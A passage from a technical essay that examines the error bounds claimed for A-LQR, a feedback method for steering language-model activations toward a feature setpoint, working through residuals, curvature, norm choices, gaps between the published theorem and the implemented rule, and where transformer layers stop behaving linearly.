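All the slack in the bound comes from this last step, because taking norms discards direction. If one layer contributes $(0.1,\,0)$ to the final error and another contributes $(-0.1,\,0)$, the true total is zero, but the norms add up to 0.2. In thousands of dimensions, disturbances from different layers will rarely point in the same direction, so the bound can be far above the typical error. An adversary might find a prompt for which they do, and the theorem covers that case too.

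### What each term contributes

The initial error $\delta z_1$ is the easiest quantity to bound. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the final token's activation before the first layer is that token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for it. The initial error therefore has at most one possible value per token in the vocabulary, and an engineer can compute the largest exactly. Steering can't reduce the initial error, because the first steering input is added after the first layer.

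The nominal residual arises because the average of a layer's outputs differs from its output at the average input. For example, suppose two prompts have activations $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$. The invented layer from earlier, $\varphi(a,b) = (a + 0.1\,b^2,\; b + 0.2\,ab)$, maps them to $(1,0)$ and $(1.4,\,2.4)$, which average to $(1.2,\,1.2)$. It maps the average input, $(1,1)$, to $(1.1,\,1.2)$. The residual is the difference, $(0.1,\,0)$, and it enters the bound even when the steered activation starts exactly on the nominal trajectory. A trajectory recorded from one unsteered run has no residual for that prompt, but it generally has one for every other prompt.

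The remainder term measures the curvature of the layers and grows with the square of the error.

The products of closed-loop matrices determine how much of each disturbance is left at layer $k$. The single-number LQR example, with an uncorrected factor of 1.1 and closed-loop factors of 0.397, 0.401, 0.422 and 0.550 over four layers, gives these weights:

| Where the error enters | Weight after four layers, with LQR | Weight without steering |
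|---|---|---|
| Initial error | 0.037 | 1.464 |
| Layer 1 | 0.093 | 1.331 |
| Layer 2 | 0.232 | 1.210 |
| Layer 3 | 0.550 | 1.100 |
| Layer 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If every layer adds a disturbance of at most 0.1, the disturbances together contribute at most 0.19 with LQR and 0.46 without it. The last disturbance has a weight of 1 in both columns because there is no later layer where feedback could act on it.

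As the previous section showed, a small enough $R$ brings every closed-loop matrix close to zero. The bound then shrinks to little more than $\lVert\varepsilon_{k-1}\rVert + \tfrac{L_{k-1}}{2}\lVert\delta z_{k-1}\rVert^2$, and no choice of weights can reduce it further at that layer. Stronger feedback doesn't increase any term, because A-LQR adds its input after the layer has run, so the input doesn't pass through that layer's nonlinearity. The bound is therefore smallest under the strongest feedback, even when that feedback is strong enough to ruin the text.

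In the version for video models, Hong and colleagues steer the text embeddings inside the layer, so the input passes through a nonlinearity. Their remainder term contains the squared length of the joint vector of the error and the input, which is at most $(1 + \lVert K_i\rVert^2)\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2$ in the Euclidean norm. Raising the gain $K_i$ shrinks the closed-loop matrix but can enlarge this remainder. They also assume an exact nominal trajectory. Their bound replaces $\varepsilon_i$ with a term $\xi_i$ for the effects lost when they compress the activations to a few dimensions.

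### From an implicit bound to an explicit one

The theorem bounds the error at layer $k$ in terms of $\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2$ for every earlier layer $i$. We could measure those errors and plug them in, but then we could also measure the error at layer $k$ directly. Predicting it therefore requires replacing each earlier error with its own bound.

Suppose that the same constants hold at every layer: $\lVert\hat A_k\rVert \le \rho$ with $\rho < 1$, $\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert \le \varepsilon$ and $L_k \le L$. With $e$ for an upper bound on the error at one layer, the exact recursion gives

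$$e_{\text{next}} \le \rho\,e + \varepsilon + \tfrac{L}{2}\,e^2 .$$

The right-hand side increases with $e$, so an overestimate at one layer produces an overestimate at the next. Starting from $\lVert\delta z_1\rVert$ and applying the formula repeatedly therefore gives a valid bound at each layer that contains no unknown errors.

The bound stops changing where $\tfrac{L}{2}e^2 - (1-\rho)e + \varepsilon = 0$, that is, at

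$$e_\pm = \frac{(1-\rho) \pm \sqrt{(1-\rho)^2 - 2L\varepsilon}}{L} .$$

Real solutions exist only if

$$2L\varepsilon \le (1-\rho)^2 .$$

The bound then approaches $e_-$ if the error starts below $e_+$, and grows if the error starts above $e_+$. Skifstad and colleagues remark that the bounds shrink over the layers if the closed loop contracts sufficiently relative to the linearization error. In the uniform case, this means that the error starts between $e_-$ and $e_+$. If the error starts below $e_-$, the bound rises toward $e_-$.

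For $\rho = 0.8$, $L = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the left side of the condition is 0.02 and the right side is 0.04, so the condition holds. The two solutions are about 0.59 and 3.41.

| Initial error | Bound after 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 26 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.70 | 2.28 | 0.95 |
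| 4 | 4.10 | 4.77 | 7.52 | over $10^{100}$ |

For an initial error of 3, the bound falls slowly and is still 0.95 after 26 layers, the depth of Gemma-2-2B. An initial error of 4 is only a third larger, but its bound soon exceeds any error a model could produce. The actual error may not grow this way, since the inequality gives only an upper limit, but it can match the bound. A one-dimensional layer that turns an error $e$ into exactly $0.8\,e + 0.05\,e^2 + 0.1$ satisfies all four premises, and its error follows the table. No theorem that uses only these constants could therefore guarantee a smaller error.

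With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the left side of the condition is 0.06, so the bound never settles and rises by at least 0.1 per layer from any starting error. It is still finite at any fixed depth. Starting from zero error, the bound is 3.76 after 26 layers, 6.5 after 32 and over 4,000 after 40. The threshold is thus a test of whether the error stays bounded at any depth, but bounding the error in a given model only requires running the recursion for that model's number of layers.

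Stronger feedback can restore the settled region. At $\rho = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the solutions are 0.64 and 9.36. Even at $\rho = 0$, the condition requires $2L\varepsilon \le 1$, so no choice of gains satisfies it if the layer is too curved or the nominal trajectory is too inconsistent.

Real layers have different constants, and nothing in the argument requires them to be equal. Write $\bar e_k$ for the bound at layer $k$ and set $\bar e_1 = \lVert\delta z_1\rVert$. Then compute, one layer after another,

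$$\bar e_k = \lVert\hat\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\bar e_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\,\bar e_i^2\Big).$$

In a given norm, this version is at least as tight as the product of the per-layer contraction factors, because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

### Staying where the remainder bound holds

The assumption about the remainder covers only a neighbourhood of the nominal trajectory, but the conclusion covers every layer, so the errors must stay inside that neighbourhood. The published theorem has no explicit condition to ensure this. The unrolled equation is valid without one, but replacing $\lVert r_i(\delta z_i)\rVert$ by $\tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2$ is allowed only if $\delta z_i$ lies where $L_i$ applies.

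In a one-dimensional closed loop where each layer turns an error $e$ into $0.8\,e + 0.1\,e^3 + 0.1$, an error of 1.1 becomes 1.113 and keeps growing, and an error of 2 becomes 2.5. The remainder is cubic, so its quadratic constant depends on the radius. For errors up to $h$, the smallest valid constant is $L = 0.2\,h$. Someone who examines only errors up to 0.5 finds $L = 0.1$ and, with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, gets the numbers in the table above. They would wrongly conclude that every error below 3.41 settles.

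An induction over the layers prevents this mistake. If the true error at layer $k$ is at most $\bar e_k$, and $\bar e_k$ is no larger than the radius within which $L_k$ holds, then the remainder bound applies and the true error at layer $k+1$ is at most $\bar e_{k+1}$. The same step works at layer $k+1$ if $\bar e_{k+1}$ is no larger than that layer's radius. If it is larger, the bound at layer $k+1$ still holds, but the argument can't bound the error at later layers.

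In the cubic example, suppose $L = 0.1$, the radius is 0.5, and the initial error is zero. The bound is 0.495 after 11 layers and 0.508 after 12, which exceeds the radius, so the induction stops there. Increasing the radius to $h = 1$ raises the constant to 0.2. An error of 1 then gives a bound of $0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1$ at the next layer, so any error that starts below 1 stays below 1 at every later layer.

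In general, one calculation replaces the layer-by-layer check if some radius $h$ satisfies

$$\rho\,h + \varepsilon + \tfrac{L(h)}{2}\,h^2 \le h,$$

where $L(h)$ is the constant that is valid up to that radius at every layer. The ball of radius $h$ is then forward invariant: an error that starts inside never leaves. In the cubic example, every radius from 0.618 to 1 qualifies.

Work on verifying neural controllers treats this condition as a separate task. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on software that proves properties of neural networks over whole regions of inputs, states its contraction theorem only on a forward-invariant set. It proposes constructing the set first and then checking the contraction. The contraction condition compares the distance between two points before and after one step. The system must therefore be continuous but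 need not be differentiable, so the condition would also apply to networks with kinks.

For a language model, the calculation is circular. The radius must be large enough to contain the errors that occur on real prompts, and the constant must hold for every activation within that radius, including ones that no prompt has produced. Estimates from sampled runs, which a later section examines, don't cover the whole ball.

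### Stable layers can still amplify errors

The uniform recursion requires $\lVert\hat A_k\rVert \le \rho < 1$. It is tempting to check the eigenvalues of each closed-loop matrix instead, since a fixed matrix makes errors die out exactly when all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. For an LTV system, this test fails. Suppose that a model's closed-loop matrices alternate between

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

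Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, and repeating either one eventually shrinks any error to nothing. Alternating them is another matter. The error $(0,1)$ becomes $(2,\,0.5)$ after $F$, then $(1,\,4.25)$ after $G$, $(9,\,2.125)$ after the next $F$ and $(4.5,\,19.06)$ after the next $G$. The product

$$GF = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so over 26 layers an error can grow by a factor of about 300 million. Each matrix moves error into a direction that the other one amplifies, and the eigenvalues of the separate matrices contain no information about this interaction.

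*Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) describes the same failure in continuous time, which can occur even if the eigenvalues always stay a fixed distance inside the stable range. The system is stable if the matrix also varies slowly enough. In discrete time, *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2021) lets an adversary pick the matrix at each step, but proves stability only when every choice lies in a small neighbourhood of one stable matrix.

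Either condition would require the closed-loop matrices of different layers to resemble one another. Skifstad and colleagues report that Jacobians at the same layer are similar across prompts. This supports reusing a layer's matrix for a new prompt, but it is not evidence about how matrices combine from layer to layer.

Theorem 4.2 avoids the eigenvalue mistake by using the norms of the matrix products. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so an engineer can multiply the matrices in that order and compute the norm of each product. If the matrices could come in any order, deciding whether errors stay bounded for every ordering would be undecidable in general.

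### Choosing a norm

A contraction factor below 1 depends on how one measures length. In Euclidean length, $F$ can stretch an error by a factor of 2.12, so $F$ alone fails the one-step condition even though errors under repeated $F$ die out. A Lyapunov norm repairs this by weighting the directions differently:

$$\lVert x\rVert_P = \sqrt{x^\top P x},$$

where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) gives the underlying theorem. The eigenvalues of a fixed matrix $A$ all have absolute value below 1 if and only if, for any symmetric positive definite $Q$, some positive definite $P$ solves $P = Q + A^\top P A$. The equation implies $\lVert Ax\rVert_P^2 = \lVert x\rVert_P^2 - x^\top Q x$, so every step reduces the weighted length.

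For $F$, it is enough to weight the second coordinate $c$ times as heavily as the first, which means using a diagonal $P$ with entries 1 and $c^2$. At $c = 10$, each layer shrinks the weighted length to at most 61% of its previous value.

This result must then be converted back to ordinary length. If $\underline m$ and $\overline m$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $P$, the weighted length lies between $\sqrt{\underline m}$ and $\sqrt{\overline m}$ times the ordinary one. Converting the initial error into the weighted norm and the final error out of it multiplies the bound by $\chi = \sqrt{\overline m/\underline m}$, which is 10 here. After one layer, the converted bound is 6.1 times the initial error, while the true limit is 2.12 times. The bound falls below the initial error only after five layers.

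Disturbances pay the same price. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) gives a bound for disturbances of length at most $D$ per step, which in the present notation is

$$\lVert\delta z_k\rVert \le \chi\,\rho^{\,k-1}\lVert\delta z_1\rVert + \frac{\chi D}{1-\rho} .$$

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) and *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) derive discrete-time bounds with the same square-root factor. For repeated $F$ with $c = 10$ and disturbances of at most 0.1, the long-run bound is 2.56. Summing the Euclidean norms of the actual matrix products, as in Theorem 4.2, gives a bound of 0.92.

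Curvature makes the conversion more expensive still. If an engineer has measured $\varepsilon$ and $L$ in ordinary length, the residual can grow by $\sqrt{\overline m}$ in the weighted norm, and the remainder constant by $\sqrt{\overline m}/\underline m$. The threshold for a settled region becomes

$$2\chi^2 L\varepsilon \le (1-\rho)^2 ,$$

with the conversion factor squared. For repeated $F$, different weightings give:

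| Weighting $c$ | Contraction factor $\rho$ | Conversion factor $\chi$ | Largest permitted $2L\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.118 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 0.809 | 4 | 0.0023 |
| 5 | 0.739 | 5 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 10 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.510 | 100 | 0.00002 |

The norm with the fastest contraction is a poor choice because the bound then allows very little curvature. Measuring the residual and remainder directly in the weighted norm avoids some of this loss, but the final error must still be converted from that norm.

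No single weighting makes both $F$ and $G$ contract, since their product would then contract too. An LTV system generally needs a separate matrix $P_k$ for each layer. LQR supplies a natural candidate, the matrix $S_k$ that gives the remaining cost. Rearranging the Riccati recursion gives

$$\hat A_k^\top S_{k+1}\hat A_k = S_k - Q_k - K_k^\top R_k K_k .$$

In the linear model, the squared length measured with $S_k$ therefore falls by at least $\delta z_k^\top Q_k\,\delta z_k$ at each layer.

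Letting the norm vary also makes contraction much easier to claim. Suppose an error grows by 10% per layer, but we measure it in a norm that is rescaled by a factor of $0.8/1.1$ at each layer. The measured error now contracts by a factor of 0.8 per layer, although the system has not changed. Over 26 layers, the measured error is multiplied by 0.0030. Converting back to the original norm multiplies it by about 3,940, and the product of the two factors is 11.9, the original growth. Over a finite number of layers, a suitable sequence of norms can make any system appear to contract, so a contraction factor is informative only together with the conversion factor.

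Skifstad and colleagues measure both their bound and the error in a Lyapunov norm, then divide each by the mean length of the layer's activations in that norm. A plotted value of 0.1 would thus mean a tenth of that mean length. In the unweighted Euclidean norm, the fraction could be larger or smaller.

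## From trajectory error to setpoint error

A user who sets $\lambda$ is asking for a certain feature strength, not for a certain activation. Corollary 4.3 of Skifstad and colleagues therefore turns the trajectory bound into a bound on the setpoint error, the difference between the actual feature strength and the setpoint. The size of this error is $|\alpha_k|$, where $\alpha_k = \beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k$ is the shortfall from earlier. Write $p_{k,j} = v_k^\top\hat\Phi_{k,j}$ for the row vector that turns an error at layer $j$ into its effect on the feature strength at layer $k$. Under the conditions of Theorem 4.2, the corollary gives $|\alpha_k| \le C_k$, where

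$$C_k = |p_{k,1}\,\delta z_1| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert p_{k,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

The published statement has $\varepsilon_k$ where this formula has $\varepsilon_i$, but the proof has the correct index. The proof takes the unrolled expression for $\delta z_k$ from Theorem 4.2, forms its dot product with $v_k$, and only then takes absolute values.

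### What the projection gains

Because $v_k$ has length 1, the row vector $p_{k,i+1}$ is never longer than the operator norm of $\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}$. Each term in the corollary is therefore at most as large as its counterpart in the trajectory bound, if both use Euclidean length. How much smaller it is depends on the direction of the feature. Suppose every closed-loop matrix is the matrix $F$ from the previous section, with rows $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(0,\,0.5)$. A disturbance then has these weights:

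| Layers since the disturbance | Whole trajectory | Feature along $(1,0)$ | Feature along $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.13 |

With a disturbance of length 0.1 at each of four layers and no initial error, the trajectory can be off by up to 0.67. The error along a feature in the direction $(0,1)$ is at most 0.19, because $F$ never moves error from the first coordinate into the second. For a feature along $(1,0)$ the limit is 0.66, so projecting the error onto the feature barely tightens the bound. Projection does not tighten it at all when the closed-loop matrices are multiples of the identity.

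The most recent disturbance has a weight of 1 for every feature. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most disturbances would have only a small component along $v_k$, but a worst-case bound has to allow for one that points exactly along it. The squared errors $\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2$ also still measure error in the whole activation, so an engineer must bound the entire trajectory at every earlier layer before using the corollary. If that trajectory bound explodes, the feature bound does too.

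The bound on the effect of the nominal residuals can be tightened somewhat. For a given prompt, an engineer can compute each vector $\varepsilon_i$, whose effect on the feature strength is $-p_{k,i+1}\,\varepsilon_i$. Adding these effects with their signs before taking an absolute value lets residuals from different layers cancel. Only the remainders have to be bounded by their norms, because their directions are unknown in advance.

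### When the nominal trajectory misses the setpoint

The right-hand side of the corollary contains neither $\beta_k^*$ nor $\lambda$. Taken literally, it would bound the distance to every possible setpoint at once, which is impossible. The proof assumes that the nominal trajectory already has the right feature strength at every layer, $v_k^\top\bar z_k = \beta_k^*$, but the corollary omits this premise.

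A-LQR's nominal trajectory is the average of the wanted prompts, $\bar z_k = m_k^+$, which generally doesn't have that feature strength. Write $b_k = v_k^\top\bar z_k - \beta_k^*$ for the offset. Since $m_k^+ = m_k^- + \mu_k v_k$ and $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$,

$$b_k = v_k^\top m_k^- + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_k .$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the offset vanishes only if the average of the contrast prompts, $m_k^-$, is perpendicular to the feature direction. At other layers and other values of $\lambda$, the two terms would have to cancel, which requires

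$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{v_k^\top m_k^-}{\mu_k} .$$

The right-hand side usually varies from layer to layer, but the user picks only one $\lambda$. In the two-dimensional example with averages $(3,1)$ and $(0,-3)$, the offset is zero at $\lambda = 0.52$. After the linear layer with rows $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(0.2,\,1.2)$, the averages are $(3.2,\,1.8)$ and $(-0.6,\,-3.6)$, and the required value is about 0.502. Even one linear layer therefore breaks the premise, though only slightly here.

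At the example's actual setting, $\lambda = 0.8$, the offsets are larger: $-1.4$ before the layer and $-1.97$ after it. The setpoint error is $v_k^\top\delta z_k + b_k$, so the corrected bound is

$$|\alpha_k| \le |b_k| + C_k .$$

No choice of gains reduces the first term. A controller that perfectly followed the average of the wanted prompts would still have a setpoint error of exactly $|b_k|$, and increasing $\lambda$ would not change its steering.

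The offset probably matters at the settings people use. Skifstad and colleagues compare values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.5. Over that range $b_k$ changes by $2\mu_k$, so at one end or the other it is at least as large as $\mu_k$, the full distance between the two averages. Steering is strongest at the top of the range. On a set of highly toxic prompts, A-LQR reduced Gemma-2-2B's rate of toxic continuations from 33% to 12.4% at $\lambda = 1$ and to 1.0% at $\lambda = 2.5$. If the premise held at $\lambda = 1$, the offset at $\lambda = 2.5$ would be $1.5\mu_k$.

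### Moving the nominal trajectory to the setpoint

One repair is to shift each nominal activation along the feature direction until it reaches the setpoint, to $m_k^+ - b_k v_k$. The premise then holds by construction. The cost goes into the nominal residual, which becomes

$$\varepsilon_k' = \varepsilon_k + b_k A_k v_k - b_{k+1}v_{k+1} - r_k(-b_k v_k).$$

If a layer maps the old offset $b_k v_k$ approximately to the new one, $b_{k+1}v_{k+1}$, the middle terms nearly cancel. This happens in the example above, where the shift leaves a residual of length 0.12 instead of an offset of 1.97. A curved layer adds the last term, which can grow with the square of the offset.

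The shifted trajectory depends on $\lambda$, and the theorem requires Jacobians taken at the nominal activations. A user who changed $\lambda$ would therefore have to compute new Jacobians or bound the error from keeping the old ones. At present, A-LQR lets the user change $\lambda$ without extra computation.

The moving target $z_k' = z_k + \alpha_k v_k$ has the right feature strength by definition, but using it as the nominal trajectory would make the bound circular. Its residual is $z_{k+1}' - \varphi_k(z_k')$, and $z_{k+1}'$ contains the next shortfall, $\alpha_{k+1}$, so bounding the shortfall would require a bound on a residual that already includes it.

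Hong and colleagues, whose video method comes from the same research group, state the premise explicitly in their own corollary. They assume a trajectory that stays at the setpoint throughout and obeys the model exactly. Such a trajectory generally needs its own nominal steering input. For a language model, this input always exists because steering can add any vector after a layer. In the video experiments, the input acts through the text embeddings, so some trajectories may be unreachable.

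Hong and colleagues' setpoint bound has a further term because the controller receives only a compressed activation. If compression keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the length of the feature direction, the true feature strength is $\gamma$ times the compressed strength, plus a discarded part $\eta$. For example, if the feature direction is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and compression keeps only the second coordinate, then $\gamma = 0.8$. The activation $(2,1)$ has feature strength 2, of which 1.2 comes from the discarded first coordinate. To reach a setpoint of 4, the controller must raise the second coordinate to 3.5. If it uses the same target of 3.5 for the second coordinate on a prompt whose first coordinate is 3, the feature strength is 4.6, and the controller can't detect the excess of 0.6. Hong and colleagues add this discrepancy to the bound and suggest estimating $\eta$ by its average over calibration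 prompts.

### Feedback along one direction

The second gap between the corollary and A-LQR is probably the more serious one, and it would remain even if the offset were zero everywhere. It is the mismatch noted earlier between the theorem's full feedback and A-LQR's feedback on the shortfall alone. Written in terms of the trajectory error, A-LQR's rule is

$$u_k = -K_k v_k v_k^\top\,\delta z_k \;-\; b_k K_k v_k .$$

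The matrix $v_k v_k^\top$ keeps the part of the error that lies along the feature direction and deletes everything else. So the closed-loop matrix is not $\hat A_k = A_k - K_k$ but

$$\tilde A_k = A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top ,$$

and the offset produces a constant input, $-b_k K_k v_k$, which is there even when the activation sits exactly on the nominal trajectory. The difference is easy to miss because the paper uses the symbol $\delta z_k$ both for the deviation from the nominal trajectory and for $-\alpha_k v_k$.

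Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Let every layer have the Jacobian $A = 1.1\,I$ with no curvature and no residual, and fix the gain at $K = 0.678\,I$, the value from the single-number example two layers before the end. Let the feature direction be $(1,0)$ throughout, with zero offset. Then

$$A - K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.422 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.422 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A - K v v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.422 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

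With full feedback, every error shrinks to 42% of its size at each layer. With A-LQR's rule, an error along the feature shrinks just as fast, but an error perpendicular to it grows by 10% per layer and is 10.8 times as large after 25 layers. The trajectory bound fails at the first step for the error $(0,1)$, where the bound is 0.422 and the actual error is 1.1.

A larger gain would not help, since $K$ has no effect on the perpendicular direction. More generally, if a layer's two largest stretch factors both exceed 1, no gain can make $\tilde A_k$ contract in Euclidean length, because every vector in the plane of the two corresponding directions grows, and that plane always contains a vector perpendicular to $v_k$. The published plots of stretch factors don't show whether real layers have two factors above 1, because Skifstad and colleagues normalise the values before plotting them.

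In the linear model, feedback never corrects an initial error that has no component along the feature direction at any layer. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, this requirement imposes at most 32 conditions, so errors in at least 4,064 independent directions evolve exactly as they would without feedback. Steering football and churches together, as Skifstad and colleagues do with two separate error signals, would at most double the number of conditions.

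Most of this is intended, since A-LQR is meant to leave differences unrelated to the feature alone. In the diagonal example, perpendicular errors never affect the feature strength either. Trouble starts when a layer turns perpendicular error into feature error. Change the Jacobian to

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

keep the same gain, and start with the error $(0,1)$, which has no feature component at all. The setpoint error then develops as follows:

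| Layers | No steering | A-LQR's rule | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4.72 | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 49.2 | 3.20 | under 0.001 |

A-LQR's rule is much better than nothing here, but it corrects the leak only after it happens, while the source of the leak grows. Perpendicular error also has an effect through curvature, because the remainder depends on the squared length of the whole error. An elevenfold growth in perpendicular error therefore raises the allowance for the remainder by a factor of about 117.

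Hong and colleagues' work has the same mismatch. Their theorem assumes full feedback, but the rule they run uses feedback on the feature error. They still claim bounds on setpoint tracking error in the abstract on the ICML page. The published test of the bound doesn't show whether it holds for the rule they run, because the test used a controller that tracks the full trajectory.

### A bound for the rule that A-LQR runs

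The proof of Theorem 4.2 works for the implemented rule after two substitutions. Let $\tilde\Phi_{k,j} = \tilde A_{k-1}\cdots\tilde A_j$, and treat the constant input as another disturbance. Then

$$\lVert\delta z_k\rVert \le \lVert\tilde\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\lVert\delta z_1\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\tilde\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\,D_i ,$$

$$|\alpha_k| \le |b_k| + |v_k^\top\tilde\Phi_{k,1}\,\delta z_1| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert v_k^\top\tilde\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\,D_i ,$$

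where

$$D_i = \lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + |b_i|\,\lVert K_i v_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2 .$$

As before, the first inequality must be applied layer by layer, within the radii where the constants $L_i$ hold. It is likely to be far weaker than the published one. In the uniform recursion of the previous section, with $L = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no initial error, a contraction factor of 0.8 kept the bound below 0.59 at any depth. With a factor of 1.1, as in the diagonal example, the bound is 1.98 after ten layers and over 700 after twenty.

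The second inequality is also loose because it counts the offset $|b_k|$ twice, once as a gap and once as a disturbance, even though the constant input is meant to close that gap. Suppose, in one dimension, that the layers leave the nominal activation unchanged, multiply deviations from it by 1.1, and have a constant offset $b$. With a gain of 0.678, the true setpoint error settles at $0.173\,|b|$, while the inequality allows $2.17\,|b|$.

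Shifting the nominal trajectory to the setpoint removes the double counting. The constant input disappears, and the offset survives only in the residual $\varepsilon_k'$. If the engineer also takes the Jacobians and remainder constants at the shifted activations, and measures $\delta z_i$ from them, the bound for A-LQR's rule is

$$|\alpha_k| \le |v_k^\top\tilde\Phi_{k,1}\,\delta z_1| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert v_k^\top\tilde\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_i'\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

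In the one-dimensional example, the new residual is $0.1\,b$, and the bound settles at $0.173\,|b|$, which matches the true error. I think this is the version of the bound worth computing for A-LQR as it stands.

Changing the controller is the alternative. LQR allows a weight that penalizes only feature error, $Q_k = q\,v_k v_k^\top$, with a terminal weight of the same form. (The terminal weight in the published toxicity sweeps is a multiple of the identity, which penalizes all directions equally.) Before the last activation, with $R = rI$, the resulting input is

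$$u_k = -\frac{q}{q+r}\,\big(v_{k+1}^\top A_k\,\delta z_k\big)\,v_{k+1} .$$

This controller responds to the feature error that the linear model predicts after the layer, including error that leaks in from other directions. For the error $(0,1)$ in the leaking example, A-LQR's rule adds nothing, while the feature-weighted controller with $q = r$ reduces the feature error after the layer from 0.2 to 0.1. It uses full feedback in the theorem's sense, so the original closed-loop matrix $A_k - K_k$ applies. But it ignores differences between prompts that never affect the feature under the linear model, so those differences could still grow and contribute to the remainder. It would also have to measure more than one dot product per layer, because the gains at earlier layers depend on the feature directions of all the later layers.

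## Local linearity: how far from the reference point the linear model holds

Every bound so far depends strongly on the remainder constant $L_k$. In the uniform recursion with a contraction factor of 0.8, the error settles for nominal residuals up to 0.2 if $L = 0.1$, but only up to 0.02 if $L = 1$.

### Curvature and usable distance

Move the activation a distance $t$ from $\bar z_k$ along a unit vector $n$. The layer's output traces a curve, and the linear model follows the tangent to that curve. If $\varphi_k''(s)$ is the second derivative of the output at distance $s$ along the line, Taylor's theorem gives the gap exactly:

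$$r_k(t\,n) = \int_0^t (t-s)\,\varphi_k''(s)\,ds .$$

If the norm of the second derivative never exceeds $L_k$, the remainder is at most $\tfrac{L_k}{2}t^2$. This means $L_k$ must bound the curvature in every direction at every point of the neighbourhood, so measuring the curvature only at the reference point isn't enough to determine it.

How far the linear model holds depends on the error one accepts. The remainder is at most a fixed length $\eta$ if the push satisfies $t \le \sqrt{2\eta/L_k}$. It is at most a fraction $\tau$ of the change that the linear model predicts if $t \le 2\tau\lVert A_k n\rVert/L_k$. The invented layer from earlier has $L = 0.232$ and multiplies the length of every push by at least 0.876. Its remainder stays below 0.01 for pushes up to 0.29, and below 10% of the predicted change for pushes up to 0.75.

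The tracking theorem needs the absolute version. The relative version can make a transformer look more linear than it is, because each layer adds what it computes to a copy of its input, and the copy is perfectly linear. Suppose a push of length 1 changes the computed part by 0.2 in the same direction, where the linear model predicts 0.1. The prediction is off by 8% for the layer's full output but by 50% for the computed part. That part can be a large share of the output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feed-forward output in a Llama model was 40–70% as long as the layer's full output.

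### Where a transformer layer bends

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated feed-forward networks. Each unit computes two numbers from its input, a gate $p$ and a value $q$, and outputs $\phi(p)\,q$, where $\phi$ is a smooth activation function. Adila and colleagues expand this product to first order. Carrying the expansion one step further gives the curvature:

$$\phi'(p)\,\Delta p\,\Delta q + \tfrac12\phi''(p)\,q\,\Delta p^2 .$$

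The first term would remain even if $\phi$ were a straight line, because the product of two quantities that both depend on the input is nonlinear. With the common choice $\phi(p) = p/(1+e^{-p})$, if $p$ rises from 0 to 0.2 and $q$ from 2 to 2.2, the linear model predicts an output of 0.20, and the true output is 0.242.

Attention is nonlinear in a different way. It computes token weights by applying a softmax to a set of scores, and steering the final token changes all of its scores. With two tokens, the first one's weight is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the difference between the scores. The linear model around $x = 0$ predicts that raising $x$ to 1 increases the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, close to the true 0.731. At $x = 4$ it predicts a weight of 1.5, which is impossible because weights cannot exceed 1.

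The linear model's error is harder to detect when the attention weight is already close to 0 or 1. At $x = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025, so the linear model predicts that lowering $x$ by 6 leaves the weight at 0.983, but the true weight is 0.5. The second derivative at $x = 6$ suggests an error of about 0.04, while the actual error is 0.48, because the curvature lies between the two points and local derivatives don't capture it. A prompt that switches attention from one token to another can therefore make a linear model inaccurate even if it fit very well at its reference point.

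### Normalisation

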